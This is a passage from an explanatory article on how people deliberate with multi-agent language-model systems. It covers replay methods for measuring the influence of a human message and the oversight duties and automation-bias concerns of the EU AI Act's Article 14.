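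Because the agents disagree, the software calls the host back. (Had they all said 8, it would have done so only if the answer changed under counter-evidence or the question fell into the random sample.) The host sees one argument for each answer, in random order and of about equal length, with no names and no count:

- Dividing the $200 fee by $25 a head gives 8.
- At 10 guests, the first venue costs $200 plus $50 for food, and the second costs $250.

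Next comes the pause. The software asks what would have to be true for the other answer to be right. The host writes that food would have to be free at the first venue, opens the price list and finds that it costs $5 a guest. The host then sends the agents that one fact with its source, but not the answer 10. The agents revise, and everyone votes in secret:

| | Host | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
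|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Final vote | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The software now reveals the votes and names. The result is 10, by three votes to one. The host's vote did not change the result, since the agents alone would have chosen 10 by two to one. But the fact the host shared may have changed agent B's mind, in which case the host decided the result before voting.

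These measures take several minutes, and the host could have settled this question with the price list alone, so they make sense only for decisions that are worth the time. They also do little to stop a confident mistake. If the host had misread the list and told the agents that food was free, the agents might all have moved to 8. The measures could also interfere with each other, since writing down an answer and then defending it might make the host more stubborn. An experiment would have to add them one at a time to test this.

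### ArgsBase, a working interface

*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) presents a public website where one person deliberates with several agents. The person proposes a topic, such as whether students should use AI for schoolwork. Two agents, running on Command R and Llama 3.3, make proposals and raise objections, and the person joins as a third deliberator. A moderator agent chooses who speaks next. It calls on the person at least once every three turns and never lets anyone speak twice in a row.

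The text box works only on the person's turn, so they can't interrupt. Each message shows its author's role and the name of the underlying model. Beside the conversation, a fourth agent keeps a running summary, lists of points of agreement and open questions, and a map of claims and their reasons.

ArgsBase uses different models and keeps a list of open questions, which fit the measures described above. Other features work against independence. ArgsBase doesn't ask for a private first answer and has no vote, and its list of agreements shows the person what the group thinks before the discussion ends. A language model also determines what counts as agreement.

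Turkstra and colleagues have evaluated the site only with a survey of twelve people who tried it. All twelve found it easy to use and agreed that it helped them consider several perspectives, but one complained that the agents seemed too closely aligned with the user's views. The researchers did not measure whether people reasoned or decided better, or compare the site with a single chatbot, and they say that both still need testing.

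### Testing whether the person mattered

In the party session, comparing the votes can't show whether agent B changed its vote because of the host, since B might have noticed the food on its own in the next round. To test this, the software can return to the moment just before the host's message and rerun the discussion from there many times, with and without the message.

One replay of each version isn't enough, because agents often answer differently even when nothing has changed. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed days from 30 games of Werewolf, in which agents discuss which of them is secretly a werewolf and then vote. They reworded one player's messages in simpler or richer language and compared the other players' votes with those in the original game. When they replayed the games without changes, 14.2% of these votes differed from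 the original. Rewording moved that figure by only about two points either way, which could be chance. Someone who compared the reworded replays only with the original games might have attributed every changed vote to the wording.

The unchanged replay therefore serves as a placebo. Canale and Soulis (2026) used one in *ReplayRCA* to score how well AI models repair other agents' failed office tasks. They restored the state before a chosen step, replaced the action at that step and let the agent continue in five separate runs. The score was the success rate of these runs minus that of five runs that repeated the original action. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points.

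For a human message, four versions would be useful:

| Version | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| The host's message, labelled as human | The full intervention |
| No message | What the agents would have done alone |
| A neutral message, such as "please continue" | The effect of any interruption |
| The same message, labelled as another agent's | The effect of the author's label |

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) measured the influence of a chatbot's own earlier turns by substituting neutral replacements, without leaving a gap in the conversation. The relabelled version matters because Batra and colleagues found that identical text can have a substantially different influence when the prompt attributes it to the reading agent instead of a peer. If the host's fact about food has the same influence under another agent's name, that influence came from the content rather than the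 host's status.

Comparing single replays with and without the host's message can make the message seem to change results when it doesn't. Suppose the agents are right in 70% of replays whether or not the host speaks. Then 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of pairs will look like helpful changes and another 21% like harmful ones. It is safer to calculate the share of right results with and without the message for each discussion, and then count the discussions in which the message clearly raised or lowered that share. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) uses a strict rule of this kind, counting a deletion as effective only if the behaviour becomes at most half as common and the two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

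The number of replays depends on the size of the effect. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance of a right result with the message and *p*<sub>0</sub> the chance without it, each version needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)²

replays. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

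| Right without the message | Right with the message | Replays of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 21 |
| 40% | 60% | 95 |
| 45% | 55% | 389 |
| 47.5% | 52.5% | about 1,570 |

The formula gives a slightly optimistic result for the smallest number. Five replays are too few to judge a single message. If four of the five come out right, the true rate could be from 28% to 99%. Canale and Soulis could use five because they averaged over 62 failed runs.

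To learn whether people's messages help in general, it is better to collect more discussions than to replay each one more often. Suppose the true effect varies between discussions with a standard deviation of 20 points and the agents are right about half the time. With 50 discussions and five replays of each version, the standard error of the average effect is about 5.3 points. Increasing the replays to 20 lowers it to 3.6. Doubling the discussions to 100 and keeping five replays lowers it to 3.7, and takes half as many replays in total as the 20-replay design.

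Another method takes less computation because it estimates influence from the transcript, without replays. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) give a participant credit whenever another one moves towards the position that participant held in the previous round, with more credit if the mover gives good reasons. They then calculate how unequally the credit is shared, from 0 when everyone has the same influence to 1 when one participant has it all. This method can count a coincidence as influence. For example, if agent B rereads the question and switches to 10 just after the host speaks, the host gets the credit.

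Replays can show that a message changed what the agents did next, but can't show how they reasoned. Developers also update their models, so a replay run months later may not involve the same agents. Replays can't measure the agents' influence on people either, because the host can't forget what the agents wrote and start again.

### What EU law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Whether a multi-agent debate counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. A debate used to rank job applicants, for example, would normally count.

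The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. The Article also requires the system to enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, especially when it gives information or recommendations for human decisions. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

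When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This is the closest the Article comes to requiring independent judgement, but both people can see the system's proposed match before they decide.

The duties for high-risk systems apply later than the EU first planned. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

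One argument against relying on such duties is that overseers may approve decisions without checking them. Even a trained overseer who has been warned about automation bias and given a stop button may approve nearly everything. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment could reject any recommendation, but the AI's failure still made them less accurate than they were alone. Berger and colleagues describe a paradox in which the usual arrangement, where AI advises and a person decides, preserves the person's right to the final say but can weaken their ability to use it. Human approval may also reassure the public and shift the blame to the overseer, who is often badly placed to detect the fault.

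The reply is that this is a reason to improve oversight, not to remove the person. Article 14 makes the developer responsible for the design, so a system whose errors are almost impossible to notice arguably fails the test, however many people sign off its results. Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share the responsibility, because they can monitor thousands of cases for faults that one busy doctor would miss. Without a human decision-maker, patients and defendants would also have nobody with authority to hear their objections.

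The reply is convincing only if someone defines effective oversight. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. When the AI was always wrong, the doctors' 58% easily met the first standard but failed the second. Article 14 sets neither standard, and it doesn't require overseers to catch a particular share of errors. To tell real checking from routine approval, regulators could ask for the overseers' first answers, how often they overrule the system and how many planted errors they catch.
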